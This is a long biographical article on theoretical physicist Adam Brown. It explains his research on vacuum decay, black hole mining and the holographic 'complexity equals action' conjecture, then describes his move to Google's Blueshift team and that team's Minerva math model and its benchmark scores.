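# Adam Brown: from theoretical physics to leading the Blueshift team at Google DeepMind

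## Education and early research on vacuum decay

Adam Brown is a theoretical physicist who leads Blueshift, a Google DeepMind team that works on scientific and mathematical reasoning in artificial intelligence. He is also a core contributor to Gemini, Google's family of large language models, according to an Aspen Public Radio lecture notice from January 2026. These models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, and developers usually train them further to answer questions and solve problems. Before Google, Brown spent more than a decade studying the early universe, black holes and quantum computation at Columbia, Princeton and then Stanford. He joined Google in 2018, and Stanford still listed him with a visiting appointment in April 2025.

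Brown studied physics and philosophy at Oxford and took his doctorate at Columbia, according to Aspen Center for Physics' *Meet Our Physicists*. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes long-term technology, says more loosely that he came to gravitational physics through mathematics in Great Britain. Neither organization gives the dates of his degrees, his thesis title or his supervisor's name. *Thermal derivation of the Coleman-De Luccia tunneling prescription* (Brown and Weinberg, 2007) lists his address as Columbia in June 2007, when he held a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship. His coauthor, Erick Weinberg, worked in the same department, but their joint paper does not show that Weinberg supervised the doctorate. By April 2010 Brown was at the Princeton Center for Theoretical Science and the Princeton physics department, according to the addresses in *Small Steps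 and Giant Leaps in the Landscape* (Brown and Dahlen, 2010). He was still at Princeton on March 23, 2011, when he spoke at the Institute for Advanced Study's *Physics Group Meeting* (2011).

### How a vacuum decays

Most of Brown's papers from these years concern vacuum decay. Here, a vacuum is a stable or long-lived local energy minimum of the fields that fill space, and it determines the physical constants measured in it. A theory can have more than one vacuum. Suppose a graph of energy density against a field's value has two valleys of different depths, separated by a hill. In classical physics, a universe that settles in the shallower valley stays there forever. Quantum mechanics allows the field to tunnel through the hill to the deeper valley, so the shallower one is called a "false vacuum".

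Coleman (1977), in *Fate of the false vacuum*, worked out how this happens. The whole of space does not cross the hill at once. A small bubble of the lower-energy vacuum appears somewhere and grows, much as a bubble of vapor grows in a superheated liquid. The bubble's wall costs energy and its interior releases energy. If σ is the tension of the wall (its energy per unit area) and ε is the difference in energy density between the two vacua, a bubble of radius r at rest has energy

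E(r) = 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε.

The cost grows with the square of the radius and the gain with its cube, so a small bubble runs at a loss and a large one at a profit. Tunneling conserves energy, and the bubble has to appear at the size where the two terms cancel:

R = 3σ/ε.

From there the wall accelerates outward and almost immediately approaches the speed of light. Coleman pointed out that someone in its path would get essentially no warning. He also found that all the energy released goes into the wall, so the wall leaves only the new vacuum behind it.

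The chance of such a bubble per unit of volume and time is proportional to exp(−B). To get B, Coleman found the path of least resistance through the barrier and computed its action, a measure of how strongly the barrier suppresses that path. For a bubble with a thin wall the action is 2π²R³σ − ½π²R⁴ε. Putting in R = 3σ/ε gives, in natural units (where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant both equal 1),

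B = 27π²σ⁴/(2ε³).

Both results leave out gravity and hold only when the wall is thin compared with the radius, as it is when ε is small.

Doubling the tension doubles the radius but multiplies B by 2⁴, or 16. If B was 100, it rises to 1,600, and the decay slows by a factor of e¹⁵⁰⁰, roughly 10⁶⁵¹. Because the decay rate is so sensitive to B, physicists in the field spend most of their effort on B and treat the factor multiplying the exponential as a detail. When several decays are possible, the one with the smallest B is nearly always the fastest.

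### The thermal derivation

Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia added gravity to the theory of vacuum decay in 1980. They based their method for calculating the decay rate on an analogy with flat space, without deriving it, and it had some odd features in de Sitter space, a universe with a positive cosmological constant. This constant is the energy density of empty space that drives the universe's accelerating expansion. Every observer in de Sitter space has a horizon, a distance beyond which no signal will ever reach them.

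The recipe uses a "bounce", a solution of the field equations in imaginary time that traces the path through the barrier and back. Coleman and De Luccia took a slice through the middle of the bounce to describe all of space just after the decay, including places beyond the observer's horizon. The field never reaches its false-vacuum value anywhere in the bounce, even though the decay is supposed to start from the false vacuum.

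Brown and Weinberg considered only the region inside one observer's horizon. An observer there measures a temperature T = 1/(2πL), where L is the distance to the horizon, so the field in that region behaves as a warm system. A thermal fluctuation can help the field escape by lifting it part of the way up the hill, after which it tunnels through the rest. The probability of a fluctuation of energy E falls as exp(−E/T), while the probability of the tunneling that follows rises with E. The most likely route maximizes the product of the two probabilities. Brown and Weinberg calculated the rate for this route and recovered exactly the Coleman-De Luccia rate.

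Brown and Weinberg reinterpreted the bounce. In their reading, half of the middle slice describes the region before tunneling and the other half describes it afterward, and the calculation does not describe anything beyond the horizon. This also explains the missing false vacuum, because tunneling from a thermally excited state is always easier than tunneling from the bottom of the valley. Stephen Hawking and Ian Moss had first presented a related solution as a jump of the entire universe to the top of the hill, but in the new reading it is a thermal fluctuation in a single horizon-sized region. Brown and Weinberg also gave a reason to discard "oscillating" bounces, which seemed to create two bubbles at once in the older reading.

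Their proof assumes that the shape of spacetime is fixed, which is valid only if the energy density varies little between the two valleys compared with its overall size. They argued that the new interpretation should also hold in the general case, but they did not derive it.

### Small steps, giant leaps and bubbles of nothing

At Princeton, Brown and Alex Dahlen studied which decay happens first when a vacuum can decay in very many ways. The question comes from theories with extra dimensions of space, such as string theory. In these theories, the extra dimensions are curled up too small to see. Flux, a field resembling a magnetic field, threads through them and keeps them from collapsing. Flux comes in whole units, and each combination of units gives a different vacuum with its own cosmological constant. Physicists call the collection of these vacuums a landscape. In a decay, a charged membrane,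 or brane, forms the wall of the bubble and removes some of the flux inside. A vacuum with 100 units might lose one, 50 or all of them.

In *Small Steps and Giant Leaps in the Landscape*, Brown and Dahlen argued that a vacuum can decay faster through a large drop in energy than through a small one. This matters for string theory because new, fast ways to decay threaten the stability of its vacua with a positive cosmological constant. A second paper, *Giant Leaps and Minimal Branes in Multi-Dimensional Flux Landscapes* (2010), applied the argument to a well-known proposal by Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski, which uses many kinds of flux to produce so many vacua that a good number could be habitable. Brown and Dahlen found that the same variety of fluxes makes the vacua decay by giant leaps.

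Brown and Dahlen gave the fullest calculation in *Bubbles of Nothing and the Fastest Decay in the Landscape* (2010). They used a six-dimensional model in which two dimensions curl up into a sphere, and compared two extreme cases. A vacuum usually decays fastest by losing one unit of flux when it has many units of a single kind, but by losing all its flux at once when it has many kinds and only one unit of each.

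The difference comes mostly from how branes combine. Branes that carry the same kind of charge repel each other magnetically, and this exactly cancels their gravitational attraction, so a stack of n branes has n times the tension of one. Branes with different kinds of charge don't repel each other this way, so they bind, and the tension of the stack grows only as √n.

An example with ten units of flux shows the effect. If all ten belong to a single flux, their energy is proportional to the square of the number of units. If each belongs to a different flux, the energy is proportional to the number itself. In Coleman's formula, B is proportional to σ⁴/ε³, where σ is the brane tension and ε is the energy released. With a single flux, dropping one unit lowers the energy from 100 to 81. Dropping all ten lowers it to 0 but requires ten times the tension, so B is about 69 times larger. With ten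 different fluxes, dropping one lowers the energy from 10 to 9. Dropping all ten lowers it to 0 with only √10 times the tension, so B is ten times smaller. This rough estimate ignores gravity and the way the extra dimensions respond, but it agrees with the full calculation about which decay is faster.

The full calculation also overturned part of Brown and Dahlen's earlier work. In April 2010, they had treated bubble walls as thin and found that a giant leap could be the fastest decay even with a single flux. By October they had included the wall's thickness. A giant leap has a thick wall, which takes up part of the interior whose lower energy must offset the energy of the wall. In the single-flux case, the bubbles are too small to make up for that loss.

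How a vacuum decays also depends on where it starts. In a landscape of many fluxes, a vacuum with a high cosmological constant tends to decay in a few small steps and then one very large one. For the highest vacua, the most likely decay is for the extra dimensions to expand without limit. If the cosmological constant is zero or negative, the smallest steps are impossible. The space inside such a bubble has negative curvature, which makes its volume grow no faster than its area once the bubble is large, so the interior never releases enough energy to form the wall.

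When all the flux is gone, nothing holds the extra dimensions open, so they shrink to zero size and spacetime ends at the surface of the bubble, which is called a bubble of nothing. Edward Witten discovered the first one in 1982, in a model with one extra dimension and no flux. Space looks ordinary outside a certain radius. At that radius the extra dimension closes off smoothly, and inside that radius there is no space. The hole then grows at close to the speed of light. Brown and Dahlen reached their version by removing more and more flux. As they did so, the interior became more sharply curved, until in the limit the bubble had a surface area but no volume.

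Brown and Dahlen concluded that if we live in a landscape of many fluxes, which they considered plausible, we will leave it through a bubble of nothing. They did not expect this to happen soon, because even the fastest decay is generally exponentially slow. The conclusion depends on a simple model and on treating the brane as thin, an approximation that gets worse as the leap gets bigger. They expected a better treatment to give slower rates for the largest leaps. Their argument that giant leaps happen faster than small steps is therefore stronger than their argument that the leap goes all the way to nothing.

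One unresolved problem was that, for some starting points, the bounce (also called an instanton) for a medium-sized leap ceased to exist. Brown and Dahlen traced this to a much faster decay that absorbs the slower one. They gave a general account in a separate paper, *The Case of the Disappearing Instanton* (2011), in which they gave particular thanks to Weinberg.

### Triggering a decay on purpose

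Coleman's 1977 paper ended with open questions, including whether a collision between two very energetic particles could produce a bubble. Brown has since suggested that someone might one day want to produce one. He raised the idea at a 2023 workshop, according to a summary in the Foresight Institute's *Cosmological Constant @ Foresight Space Workshop ’23*. He went into more detail in *Adam Brown*, a December 2024 interview, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the fate of the universe.

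If the cosmological constant does not change, the expansion of space is carrying galaxies more than about a dozen billion light-years away permanently out of reach. That leaves a finite supply of usable energy and, eventually, a universe in which nothing more can happen. Brown suggested that our distant descendants, who would have tens of billions of years to prepare, might escape this by setting off a decay into a vacuum much like ours but with a lower cosmological constant. They would have to keep the constant from falling below zero, because a universe with a negative cosmological constant eventually collapses.

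Brown imagines a machine somewhat like a particle accelerator. It would need more energy than present colliders can supply, but much less than the mass of a human body contains. He expects controlling the bubble to be the hard part. It has to be big enough to grow instead of collapsing under its own surface tension, it must not turn into a black hole, and it has to contain the right vacuum. A bubble that also changed the strength of electromagnetism would kill everyone inside. Brown told Patel that, because the bubble would spread at nearly the speed of light and nobody could opt out, a civilization able to do this would need a government strong enough to stop individuals from trying it.

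Other physicists are divided on whether it is possible at all. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues wrote to 105 researchers and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents put the chance that our vacuum can decay at 45.6% and, assuming that it can, the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger a decay at 18.8%. Few answers were close to that second average, since 11 of the 20 respondents answered 0% and five answered 90% or more. Some of the skeptics argued that if anything could trigger a decay, the heat of the early universe or some natural event since then would already have done so. The five who gave high answers reasoned, much as Brown does, that a sufficiently advanced civilization can do whatever physical law permits.

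The skeptics' argument is weaker against a process that needs delicate control, as Brown says this one does, than against one that needs only raw energy. But the survey asked about reaching any lower-energy vacuum, while Brown's plan requires a particular, habitable one, which is much harder. The survey was also not independent of Brown. *Vacuum Decay*, its forum version, thanks him and the researcher Carl Shulman for inspiration and for comments on the questions.

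Brown told Patel that the existence of different minima is very well established in physics, and that if our vacuum can decay, quantum mechanics guarantees that it eventually will. He called deliberately steering a decay "more speculative", though consistent with the known laws. In one theory, our universe began as a bubble inside a larger universe with a higher cosmological constant, so what we see as the Big Bang was a local vacuum decay. Brown described this theory as speculative, "but not wild". When Patel pressed him for a probability, he said about 50%. He added that his real figure was slightly higher, but he had rounded it down out of humility because physicists are still working out how to combine quantum mechanics with an expanding universe.

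## Black holes and quantum complexity at Stanford

Brown moved to Stanford between July 2012, when he still gave Princeton as his address, and September 2015, when he was at the Stanford Institute for Theoretical Physics. There he taught general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Patel has mentioned his 20-lecture graduate course on the subject. Brown also worked with Leonard Susskind, a Stanford physicist and one of the founders of string theory, on how the inside of a black hole relates to computation. His best-known earlier paper on black holes dates from his last years at Princeton and deals with a more practical question.

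### Mining a black hole

In classical physics, nothing can take energy out of a black hole that has no charge or spin. Stephen Hawking showed in 1974 that, because of quantum mechanics, a black hole gives off faint thermal radiation, now called Hawking radiation, and slowly loses energy. Larger black holes are colder. One with the mass of the sun is only billionths of a degree above absolute zero, so it takes an extremely long time to evaporate.

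In *Tensile Strength and the Mining of Black Holes* (2012), which a journal published in 2013, Brown gives the lifetime of a hole of mass M as

t = 5120π b G²M³/(ħc⁴),

where b is a number of order one that depends on which massless particles exist. Setting b = 1 and using the sun's mass gives about 2 × 10⁶⁷ years, or roughly 10⁵⁷ times the present age of the universe, and the paper has the same figure. Brown told Patel in 2024 that the answer was about 10⁵⁵ times the age of the universe, which is too low by a factor of 100. The slip does not affect his argument, which is about how the lifetime grows with the mass.

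A black hole's evaporation time is proportional to the cube of its mass, M. In Planck units, where G, ħ and c all equal 1, the hole emits about one particle in the time light takes to cross it, which is proportional to M. Each particle carries away an energy of about 1/M, so the hole has to emit about M² particles to evaporate, which takes a time of about M³.

In the early 1980s, William Unruh and Robert Wald proposed a way to speed up a black hole's evaporation. Most of the radiation just outside the horizon falls back in, because a photon there escapes only if it is heading almost straight up. Unruh and Wald suggested lowering a box on a rope, filling it with this radiation and hauling it out. A photon collected this way yields no more energy than one that escapes by itself, but many more can be collected. If χ is the factor by which gravity slows clocks at the depth of the box, about 1/χ²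 photons are available in each light-crossing time, which is about ten microseconds for a hole of the sun's mass. A box lowered to χ = 1/M could collect M² photons in that time, and the hole's lifetime would fall from M³ to M.

Brown found that the rope makes this impossible. Waves travel along a rope at a speed of √(T/μ), where T is the tension and μ is the mass per unit length. They cannot outrun light, so

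T ≤ μc².

The paper derives the same limit from the null energy condition, a general restriction that all matter observed so far obeys when averaged over suitable distances. The hypothetical strings of string theory reach the limit exactly, while carbon nanotubes reach at most a hundred-millionth of it.

When such a string hangs from far away down to the horizon, its lower parts feel stronger gravity but have less string below them to hold up. These effects cancel, so the tension needed is exactly μc² along the whole string. The string can support only its own weight. Cutting off the lower end frees only enough strength to hold a box no heavier than the missing piece. A weaker rope would have to be thick at the top and thin at the bottom. Long before it reached the depths of interest, either the top would be heavy enough to collapse into a black hole or the bottom would be thin enough to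 melt in the Hawking radiation.

The box has to obey the same limit. Its floor sags, and Brown calculated that a box hanging from one rope can be only about as wide as one wavelength of the radiation around it. Each rope therefore lifts about one photon per light-crossing time. Collecting more requires more ropes, and their combined weight must not cause a collapse. If each rope has mass per unit length μ, the number of ropes cannot exceed about 1/μ in Planck units, and the lifetime cannot fall below

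t ≈ μM³.

Mining with a given kind of rope therefore shortens the life of the largest black holes by a fixed factor, but their lifetime still scales with the cube of their mass, M. Brown told Patel that the lifetime can never scale with less than the cube, which simplifies the paper's result. An engineer who could choose any rope could use a lighter one for a bigger hole, but a rope that was too light would melt. The best compromise gives a lifetime of about M², still much longer than M.

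Boxes are also unnecessary. Albion Lawrence and Emil Martinec had shown in the 1990s that radiation escapes along a bare string hanging through the horizon, and Valeri Frolov and Dmitri Fursaev later proposed using many strings at once. Brown found that strings work as fast as boxes and have fewer parts that can fail. He also ruled out holding the box up by putting it in orbit, firing rockets or building a rigid sphere around the hole, because all three methods fail inside one and a half times the horizon's radius.

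It remains unclear whether a deep principle explains the result. In a universe with more dimensions of space, the same limits on rope allow much faster mining, and with more than five, a black hole's lifetime can grow more slowly than M. Brown told Patel that he took up the problem because fast mining conflicted with his intuitions about information. On closer study those intuitions "didn't really make sense", and he no longer has a strong reason why fast mining fails beyond the calculation.

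### Holography and the growing interior

Brown's work with Susskind starts from a limit on information. Ordinarily, the data in a pile of hard drives grows with the pile's volume. But a large enough pile collapses into a black hole, and the information in a black hole is proportional to its surface area. Jacob Bekenstein and Hawking worked out that the maximum information in any region is its surface area divided by 4Għ, in units where c = 1.

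A region with gravity can thus hold only as much information as a system without gravity in one fewer dimension. Holography is the stronger claim that a quantum system without gravity, on the boundary of a region, can describe everything inside it. Juan Maldacena found the first precise example in the late 1990s. It applies to anti-de Sitter space, which has a negative cosmological constant. Our universe has a positive one. As Brown told Patel, the example therefore doesn't describe our universe, but it does show that a consistent theory of quantum gravity can exist.

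In this setting, a black hole corresponds to a hot plasma on the boundary. Two plasmas that are entangled in a particular way correspond to two black holes joined by a wormhole. The plasmas quickly reach thermal equilibrium, after which their temperature and the entanglement between their parts stop changing. But the wormhole keeps growing at a steady rate for an exponentially long time. If the boundary system describes everything, something in it must also keep changing.

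Susskind proposed in 2014 that this quantity is quantum complexity: the smallest number of simple operations, or gates, needed to build a state from a simple starting state. A chaotic system goes on getting more complex long after it looks settled, for a time of order e^S, where S is its entropy. Douglas Stanford and Susskind then suggested that complexity is proportional to the volume V of the largest slice through the wormhole:

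C ~ V/(Gℓ).

The weak point was that the theory didn't explain the choice of the length ℓ, which had to be the curvature radius of the surrounding space for a large black hole and the radius of the hole for a small one.

### Complexity equals action

In *Complexity Equals Action* (2015), Brown, Daniel Roberts, Susskind, Brian Swingle and Ying Zhao proposed a replacement. Multiplying the top and bottom of the old formula by ℓ gives Vℓ/(Gℓ²). The numerator is now roughly a volume of spacetime, and 1/ℓ² is proportional to the cosmological constant. A volume of spacetime times the cosmological constant is the kind of term that appears in the action of general relativity, the quantity from which Einstein's equations follow. They conjectured that

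C = action/(πħ).

The action is that of the Wheeler-DeWitt patch, which is the region between light rays sent inward from a chosen moment on each boundary, toward both the future and the past. The patch reaches deep into the black hole. The factor of π is a convention.

A longer companion paper, *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015), has the calculations. As time passes on the boundary, the patch gains a thin strip on one side and loses one on the other. Outside the horizon the changes cancel. At late times only the part of the new strip between the horizon and the singularity matters. In four spacetime dimensions, for a neutral hole with horizon radius r, the interior of the strip adds action at a rate of −r³/(2Gℓ²) and its edges add r/G + 3r³/(2Gℓ²). The sum is (r/G)(1 + r²/ℓ²), which is exactly 2M. Complexity therefore grows at the rate

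dC/dt = 2M/(πħ).

The same answer holds for neutral black holes of every size and in every number of dimensions. Under the volume conjecture, the rate depended on the black hole's size and the number of dimensions.

If complexity counts operations, this rate means that neutral black holes compute exactly at a limit Seth Lloyd proposed in 2000. Lloyd argued that no computer can perform more than 2E/(πħ) operations per second, because a quantum system with average energy E needs at least a time πħ/(2E) to change into a fully distinct state. Under this limit, a 100-gram processor could in principle reach 10⁵⁰ operations per second, while one from 2015 managed about 10¹². Brown and colleagues conjectured that neutral black holes are the fastest computers in nature. They added that such a computer would be no use for playing chess, because it only carries out its own evolution, and translating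 another problem into that form would take as much work as solving it.

The match with Lloyd's limit is exact partly because of the choice of a factor of π, so the real evidence is that the same choice works for every neutral black hole.

### Tests on other black holes

Energy tied up in charge or rotation is not available for computing, so Brown and colleagues proposed a tighter limit for these cases. For a hole with charge Q and electric potential μ, it is

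dC/dt ≤ (2/πħ)[(M − μQ) − (M − μQ)₀],

where the subscript marks the lowest value possible at that potential. Rotating holes in three spacetime dimensions pass the test. Their action grows at 2√(M² − J²/ℓ²), where J is the angular momentum, and this equals the limit. So do charged holes in four dimensions that are much smaller than ℓ, with a rate of 2√(M² − Q²/G). In both cases growth stops when the hole has as much spin or charge as its mass allows.

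Larger charged holes break the tighter limit. For a very large hole whose mass M is only slightly above the minimum M_Q for its charge, the action grows at about √(6M_Q(M − M_Q)), while the limit is 4(M − M_Q). The growth rate is about six times the limit when the mass is 1% above the minimum and about 60 times the limit at 0.01%, and the ratio increases without bound as the mass approaches the minimum. The volume conjecture has the same problem.

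Brown and colleagues argued that the calculation probably describes the wrong object. If light charged particles exist, they gather around a highly charged hole in a cloud called "hair", which changes both the hole and the lowest-energy state used in the limit. Supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between types of particle, can prevent such clouds around small charged holes, and a particle cannot have large angular momentum without large energy. This matches the cases where the limit held and those where it failed. For one known type of hole with hair, the roughly estimated growth is close to the limit. But the explanation works only if every large charged hole of this kind grows hair in a complete theory of quantum gravity. They had examples and general arguments for that, but no proof.

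Disturbing the hole gives a more detailed test. Suppose someone had made a tiny change to the boundary system a time t in the past. To build the resulting state, one can run the system backward by t, make the change and run it forward again. The two runs would cancel completely without the change, and even with it they cancel until the disturbance has spread through the whole system, which takes a "scrambling time" t*. The complexity should therefore grow in proportion to 2(t − t*) rather than 2t. This delay is called the switchback effect. On the gravity side, the disturbance becomes a shock wave that lengthens the wormhole, and the action shows the same delay, even with many shocks at different times and places. The action also behaves as expected when a static shell of matter surrounds the hole. The shell adds nothing to the action's growth, and its gravity slows that growth by the same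 factor as it slows clocks inside the shell.

### Objections and replies

The number of gates depends on the choice of gates and starting state, so complexity has no single value. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped for a better definition. The action has a related ambiguity, because terms added at the edge of a region change its value without changing the equations of motion. For example, electrically and magnetically charged black holes should gain complexity at the same rate, but the electromagnetic part of the action has opposite signs in the two cases. An extra edge term fixes this, and Brown and colleagues asked what principle determines which terms to include.

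The 2M rate also holds only at late times. In their three-dimensional example, Brown and colleagues had already found an early contribution that became infinite as they removed the cutoff in their calculation, and wrote that they did not understand its physics. Carmi, Chapman and colleagues (2017), in *On the Time Dependence of Holographic Complexity*, followed the growth from the beginning. For two-sided neutral black holes in four or more spacetime dimensions, the action stays constant for a time of about ħ divided by the temperature. It then falls briefly before rising faster than 2M, and its growth rate approaches 2M from above. The action therefore violates Lloyd's limit for every such black hole they examined. By contrast, the volume's growth rate approaches its final value from below.

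Carmi and colleagues considered several replies. The definition may not apply to times shorter than the thermal time, and averaging over that time removes the initial dip but not the overshoot. The limit may hold only for times much longer than the thermal time, when the excess is negligible, or Lloyd's assumptions about gates may not fit this setting. They also reported that the growth rate of a one-sided black hole formed by collapse simply rises to its final value. These replies preserve the late-time result, but not a strict speed limit at every moment.

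The size of the overshoot also depends on an arbitrary constant in the treatment of the patch's edges. Expressing this constant in terms of the boundary system introduces a new length scale, so the action conjecture does not entirely fix the problem it was meant to solve, though the constant does not affect the late-time growth rate. Carmi and colleagues noted that the same arbitrary choice appears when physicists define complexity directly for simple quantum fields. *Holographic complexity of hyperbolic black holes* (2023) gives examples, for some parameter values, in which growth stays above Lloyd's limit even at late times.

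Belin, Myers and colleagues raised a broader challenge in *Does Complexity Equal Anything?* (2021). They replaced the volume of a slice with the total of a chosen function of the spacetime's curvature along it, and took the slice that made this total largest. The mathematics is the same as for a particle moving over a hill. At late times the slice lies mostly along one fixed radius inside the hole, so each extra second adds the same amount to the total. The total grows this way for any function whose "hill" has a peak behind the horizon. There are infinitely many such functions, and they all show the switchback effect too. The group extended the result to regions of spacetime in *Complexity Equals Anything II* (2022).

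Steady growth and the switchback effect had been the main evidence for both the volume and the action. If infinitely many other quantities behave the same way, that evidence cannot single out the action. Belin and colleagues saw the variety as a strength. Complexity depends on the choice of gates, so its gravitational counterpart should also have many versions that share only the pattern of growth. On this view, Brown and Susskind's group found one good measure among many, and the exact coefficient 2M/(πħ) matters much less.

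By March 2025 the field had grown enough for Baiguera, Balasubramanian and colleagues to write a review, *Quantum complexity in gravity, quantum field theory, and quantum information science*, but the question was still open in 2026. *Quantization-scheme-Independent Energy and Its Implications for Holographic Bounds* (2026) still uses the action conjecture and treats Lloyd's limit as a condition that any acceptable proposal must meet. *AdS/CFT to dS/CFT* (2026) lists the action as one option alongside the volume, the spacetime volume and the "anything" family. The case is stronger on the quantum side. According to *Codimension-Zero Holographic Complexity and Spectral Three-Point Correlators* (2026), later work has confirmed that complexity grows linearly in chaotic systems generally, as the black hole argument had suggested.

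### The second law, the python's lunch and later papers

In *The Second Law of Quantum Complexity* (2018), Brown and Susskind argued that complexity behaves much like entropy. A system below its maximum complexity will almost certainly become more complex, and reversing this takes very fine control. They called the gap between a system's current and maximum complexity "uncomplexity" and treated it as a resource. A system at maximum complexity can do no useful computation, just as a system in equilibrium can do no work. For a black hole, uncomplexity corresponds to the interior that someone jumping in could still reach. Zhao (2017), in *Uncomplexity and Black Hole Geometry*, extended the idea to someone who controls only one of two entangled black holes. That person has no uncomplexity at first, but throwing in a single photon gives them uncomplexity of order e^S.

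*The Python's Lunch* (2019), by Brown, Hrant Gharibyan, Geoffrey Penington and Susskind, concerns the difficulty of decoding the information that Hawking radiation carries away from a black hole. Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden had argued that decoding it would take exponentially long, even though the state of the hole and its radiation is fairly simple to make. Brown and his coauthors traced the difficulty to the shape of the wormhole that connects the hole to its radiation. The wormhole bulges between two necks, like a snake that has just eaten. They conjectured that the number of steps needed grows as e^(ΔS/2), where ΔS is the difference in entropy between the bulge and the wider neck.

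Brown has kept publishing physics since he joined Google. *Quantum Gravity in the Lab* (2019), with Susskind and others, proposed tabletop experiments in which quantum information would move between two entangled systems as if through a wormhole. In *Playing Pool with |ψ⟩* (2019), which he wrote alone, Brown showed that a known way of computing the digits of π by counting collisions between billiard balls is mathematically identical to a quantum search algorithm. In *A Quantum Complexity Lower Bound from Differential Geometry* (2021), he used a theorem about curved spaces to prove that typical quantum operations are exponentially complex under a wide range of definitions of complexity. He returned to Hawking radiation in *The Evaporation of Charged Black Holes* (2024), with Luca Iliesiu, Penington and Mykhaylo Usatyuk. They found that a non-rotating black hole with nearly the maximum charge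 stops emitting single photons and emits mostly entangled pairs of photons.

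## The move to Google and the Blueshift team

After joining Google in 2018, Brown left academic physics gradually. He kept publishing with Susskind, and in April 2025, while he still had his visiting appointment, he gave a physics colloquium on teaching large language models to do science, according to Stanford University's *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*. Patel introduced him in December 2024 as "a theoretical physicist at Stanford", but in their second interview, in 2026, he said Brown had done physics "in a previous life".

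When Patel asked in 2024 how the two careers fit together, Brown said he didn't impose narratives on them, but he called writing physics papers one by one "retail" and AI an attempt at the "wholesale production of knowledge". He said that if he hadn't written a given physics paper, perhaps nobody would have written it for years, or ever, whereas in computer science someone else would soon do the same work. But he expects AI to change the world so much that even a few days' difference there could outweigh all his physics papers.

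Patel found the first half of this surprising, because people usually explain the slow pace of physics by saying that the easy discoveries are gone. Brown replied that far fewer people work on physics problems. He estimated that high-energy theory, narrowly defined, has 100 to 300 researchers, while AI has many thousands. He added that physicists are so specialized that only a few could write any particular paper. This explains why a physicist is hard to replace, but not how much the paper is worth. The case for AI rests on the size of its effects. Brown said it would change the world, "hopefully for the better".

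### Who started Blueshift

The Aspen Center for Physics biography doesn't give the date Brown started at Blueshift. The team existed by June 30, 2022, when Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) published *Minerva*, a post on Google's research blog, and signed it as research scientists on the "Blueshift Team". Blueshift was then part of Google Research. It is now part of Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging its Brain group with DeepMind.

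Patel called Brown "a founder and lead" of the team in 2024, and Brown did not dispute the description. There is other evidence that Brown led the team, but Patel's introduction is the only source for "founder". Behnam Neyshabur, a computer scientist who joined Google in 2019, co-led Blueshift before leaving for the AI company Anthropic in late 2024, according to his homepage, *Behnam Neyshabur*.

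Guy Gur-Ari, who signed the 2022 post with Ethan Dyer, may have been another early leader. According to Augment Code, the programming-tools company he joined after Google, he led a research team at Google that worked on understanding deep learning and on training language models to solve hard reasoning tasks. The company doesn't name the team, but the description fits Blueshift. He co-founded Augment in 2022, according to Cerebral Valley's *Augment Code is Your AI Coding Agent for Real-World Codebases*, so he could have led Blueshift only in its early period. Like Brown, he was a theoretical physicist, and he had worked on black holes before moving to machine learning, according to Modern CTO's *#849 Revolutionizing AI as a Physicist with Guy Gur-Ari, Co-Founder at Augment*.

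Brown still led the team when Patel introduced him in the 2026 interview. The interview is undated, but the two men discuss a mathematical result from May 2026.

### Minerva

Blueshift's best-known early result is Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science that Google announced in the June 2022 post. At the time, language models wrote fluent prose but did badly at problems with several steps of calculation. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) kept the existing model design and changed its training data, although many researchers had thought that fixing the problem would take a new kind of model, or at least access to a calculator.

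They started with PaLM, a general language model from Google, in three sizes with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens, or word fragments, of technical text, roughly half from scientific papers and half from web pages containing mathematics. Ordinary data cleaning strips out mathematical symbols, which leaves equations mangled or missing, so the group rewrote the process to keep formulas whole. The largest model beat the smaller ones even though it trained on only 26 billion of these tokens.

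The researchers put a few solved examples before each question so that Minerva would write out its solutions. For MATH, a collection of school competition problems, they used the same four examples every time. Minerva then worked through each problem step by step and finished with an answer, without a calculator or other software.

The last ingredient was majority voting. The researchers had the model write many different solutions to the same problem, grouped them by final answer and took the most common one. This works because a problem has many possible wrong answers but usually very few right ones. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its attempts, so that a single attempt will probably be wrong. In 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes. If the other 38 are scattered over ten wrong answers, each of those gets about four, and the right answer wins easily. But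 if those 38 attempts all make the same mistake, the wrong answer wins 38 to 26, and taking more samples makes the error more certain.

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested Minerva on MATH and three other collections. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MMLU-STEM contains multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, and OCWCourses is a set of 272 university problems that the group assembled from MIT course materials. These are the scores for the largest models:

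| Test | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, voting | Best published before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 6.9% |
| OCWCourses | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% | none |
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% | 74.4% |
| MMLU-STEM | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 54.9% |

The jump on MATH from 6.9% to 50.3% makes the advance look larger than it was, because the earlier figure came from GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. When the group ran OpenAI's latest public model on MATH, it scored 19.1%. The fairest comparison is between that score and the 33.6% Minerva got from a single solution. The technical training added about 25 points on MATH but only two on GSM8K, where nearly all the improvement came from voting. On Poland's national mathematics exam, the largest model scored 65% and the mid-sized one scored 57%, the same as the national average in 2021.

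The middle-sized model could often solve a problem but had no reliable way of identifying the correct solution among its attempts. It produced the right final answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the MATH problems, but voting selected that answer on only 43.4%. Some of the rare correct answers were lucky, but after reading a sample of them, the group estimated that the model had found a properly reasoned solution to more than 68% of the problems.

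The researchers studied the errors on 201 problems that the middle-sized model solved and the smallest did not. The smallest model reasoned incorrectly on 82 of them, miscalculated on 70, misunderstood the question on 22, used a false fact on 16, and made up a mathematical object or result on four. Dyer and Gur-Ari give a typical reasoning error from a question about basketball practice, in which the model worked out the number of free throws at the fourth session and gave it as the answer for the first.

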